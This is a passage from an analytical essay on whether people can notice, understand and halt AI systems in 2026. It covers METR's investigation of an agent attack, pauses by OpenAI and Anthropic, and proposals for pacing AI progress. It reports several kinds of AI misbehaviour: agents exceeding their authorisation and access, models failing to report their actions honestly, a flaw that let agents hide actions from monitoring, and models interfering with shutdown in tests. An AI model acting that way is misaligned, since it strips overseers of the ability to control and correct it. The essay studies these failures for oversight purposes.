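Yet people had time to intervene. More than two days passed between the first message and the attack, whereas in the stock market crash of 2010 the price fell too fast for anyone to respond. A glance at the traffic once a day would probably have been enough to raise the alarm if anyone had known where to look, just as a monthly stock count would have saved Wiener's bottle manufacturer. But there was no routine for bringing the messages to a person's attention.

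It isn't clear that people ended the attack either. Activity declined after many of the agents' runs finished on 12 July, and the investigators did not know why so many had finished at about the same time.

METR's account is the best outside check on any of the 2026 incidents, and the investigators are open about its limits. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 extremely long records of agents' actions and reasoning, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, but the investigators say the report notes any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They also say they thought about whether a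 harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

The use of AI to read the records suggests that people who want to understand what a large group of agents did may have to trust other agents to summarise it. Bainbridge's operator, who could not check a single computer's decisions one by one, was in much the same position.

The news site The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations into whether particular training encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. METR acknowledges that these could take weeks or months, and in the meantime the developer has to decide whether to keep training the model.

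### Can developers halt their own systems?

In 2026 developers halted work on their own systems several times. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models after the Hugging Face attack. In September one of its research models gained limited access to the internet when it should have had none, and the company suspended all training of its most capable models. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days later, after repairing its security and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems.

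In late September OpenAI also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its best model, because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. OpenAI said the new model was better at complex professional work and followed users' directions more closely in slides and spreadsheets. Following directions in those tasks is different from staying within its authorisation when it has access to other people's computers.

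According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, Anthropic later postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work (the effort to make models behave as their developers intend). It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to help build the next one, except for safety research.

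These episodes count against the strongest version of Winner's argument. Two companies with tens of billions of dollars at stake were able to stop without collapsing. Their managers had the authority to decide and the means to act. The two earlier conditions, noticing and understanding, were weaker, since OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that its safeguards had failed to prevent.

The pauses were also short, and they did not affect most of what the companies sell. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Stopping a training run delays a company's work, but customers do not notice. Switching off a model that thousands of businesses rely on would be a much harder test of dependence.

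Governments have come closer to running that test. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because American officials had concerns. So companies can withdraw a leading model for a while, at least when customers have others to turn to.

Outsiders can confirm only some of this. They can see whether a product goes on sale, so the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and the suspension of Fable 5 are fairly secure facts, though the companies' reasons are less certain. Training happens in private, so the dates of OpenAI's September pause come from OpenAI itself. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see the new one. It still accepts that something was postponed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more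 than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

The repairs are even harder to verify. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the two groups had not checked the fixes. OpenAI's own tests also found previously unknown faults, which it says it repaired before training resumed.

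Even if a company is willing to stop a model, the model may not comply. Some models have interfered with shutdown in artificial tests, though critics say that confusing or conflicting instructions may explain much of this behavior.

### Pacing the whole field

In July 2026, before most of these pauses, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One copy lists 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. The statement warns that AI systems may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. It says that society might need more time, but that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories asked the American government to support an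 international effort to develop those tools.

The later pauses do not refute this, because a company that stops for 11 days shows only that it can stop itself, and its rivals may use those days to catch up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among developers that the pace may have to slow but that no company can slow down alone without falling behind. Competition plays the same part in the argument about gradual disempowerment, and the farmers of the 1930s, whose remedy was political, also faced it.

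Self-interest could explain some of this. A company that says it would slow down if its rivals did the same gets credit for caution without giving anything up. The pauses are better evidence of sincerity than the statement because they required a sacrifice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back one model, Mythos, from February to June. If so, that also supports the signatories' point, since few companies will make such a sacrifice repeatedly.

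The export controls are a partial counterexample, because the US government used them to force two competing companies to withdraw or delay models within the same few months. But the orders governed who could use a finished model. They did not slow research on the next one, and American officials have no such power over developers in other countries.

Pachocki wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing responsibly at full speed for much longer. Two months later he proposed a common limit based on perplexity, which Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) summarises. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower score is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's internal measure, and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Companies would agree not to go below a set score until they could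 understand and monitor their models to a defined standard. Pachocki has not named the first limit, and he concedes that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. A company could therefore respect the limit and still produce agents that are harder to supervise.

In an essay on 30 November, Amodei instead called on Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic's good example will do much in the meantime. He thinks the company's standards are still far too low, and that by racing to build powerful AI it encourages others to race as well.

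Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, makes the more basic complaint that nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice. He distinguishes it from a pause, which he thinks could leave the world worse placed when development resumes. Pacing means choosing a speed, which requires a way to measure it. Governments have not agreed on how to measure how fast AI is advancing, or on how fast is too fast.

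Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power between serving customers, safety work and research into more capable models, with an independent auditor checking the figures. A rule could then cap the share used for research into more capable models. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. They think that would most likely not be enough to prevent a disaster, and would use the year to put something more durable in place.

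All of these schemes depend on outsiders seeing inside the companies. METR has probably got furthest, with an investigation lasting some months into how much Anthropic's own AI is speeding up its research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's central estimate that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. If that is right, a three-month safety review now has to keep up with about six months of progress at the old rate. METR found nothing that would prevent further acceleration, but readers cannot fully check this because Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version.
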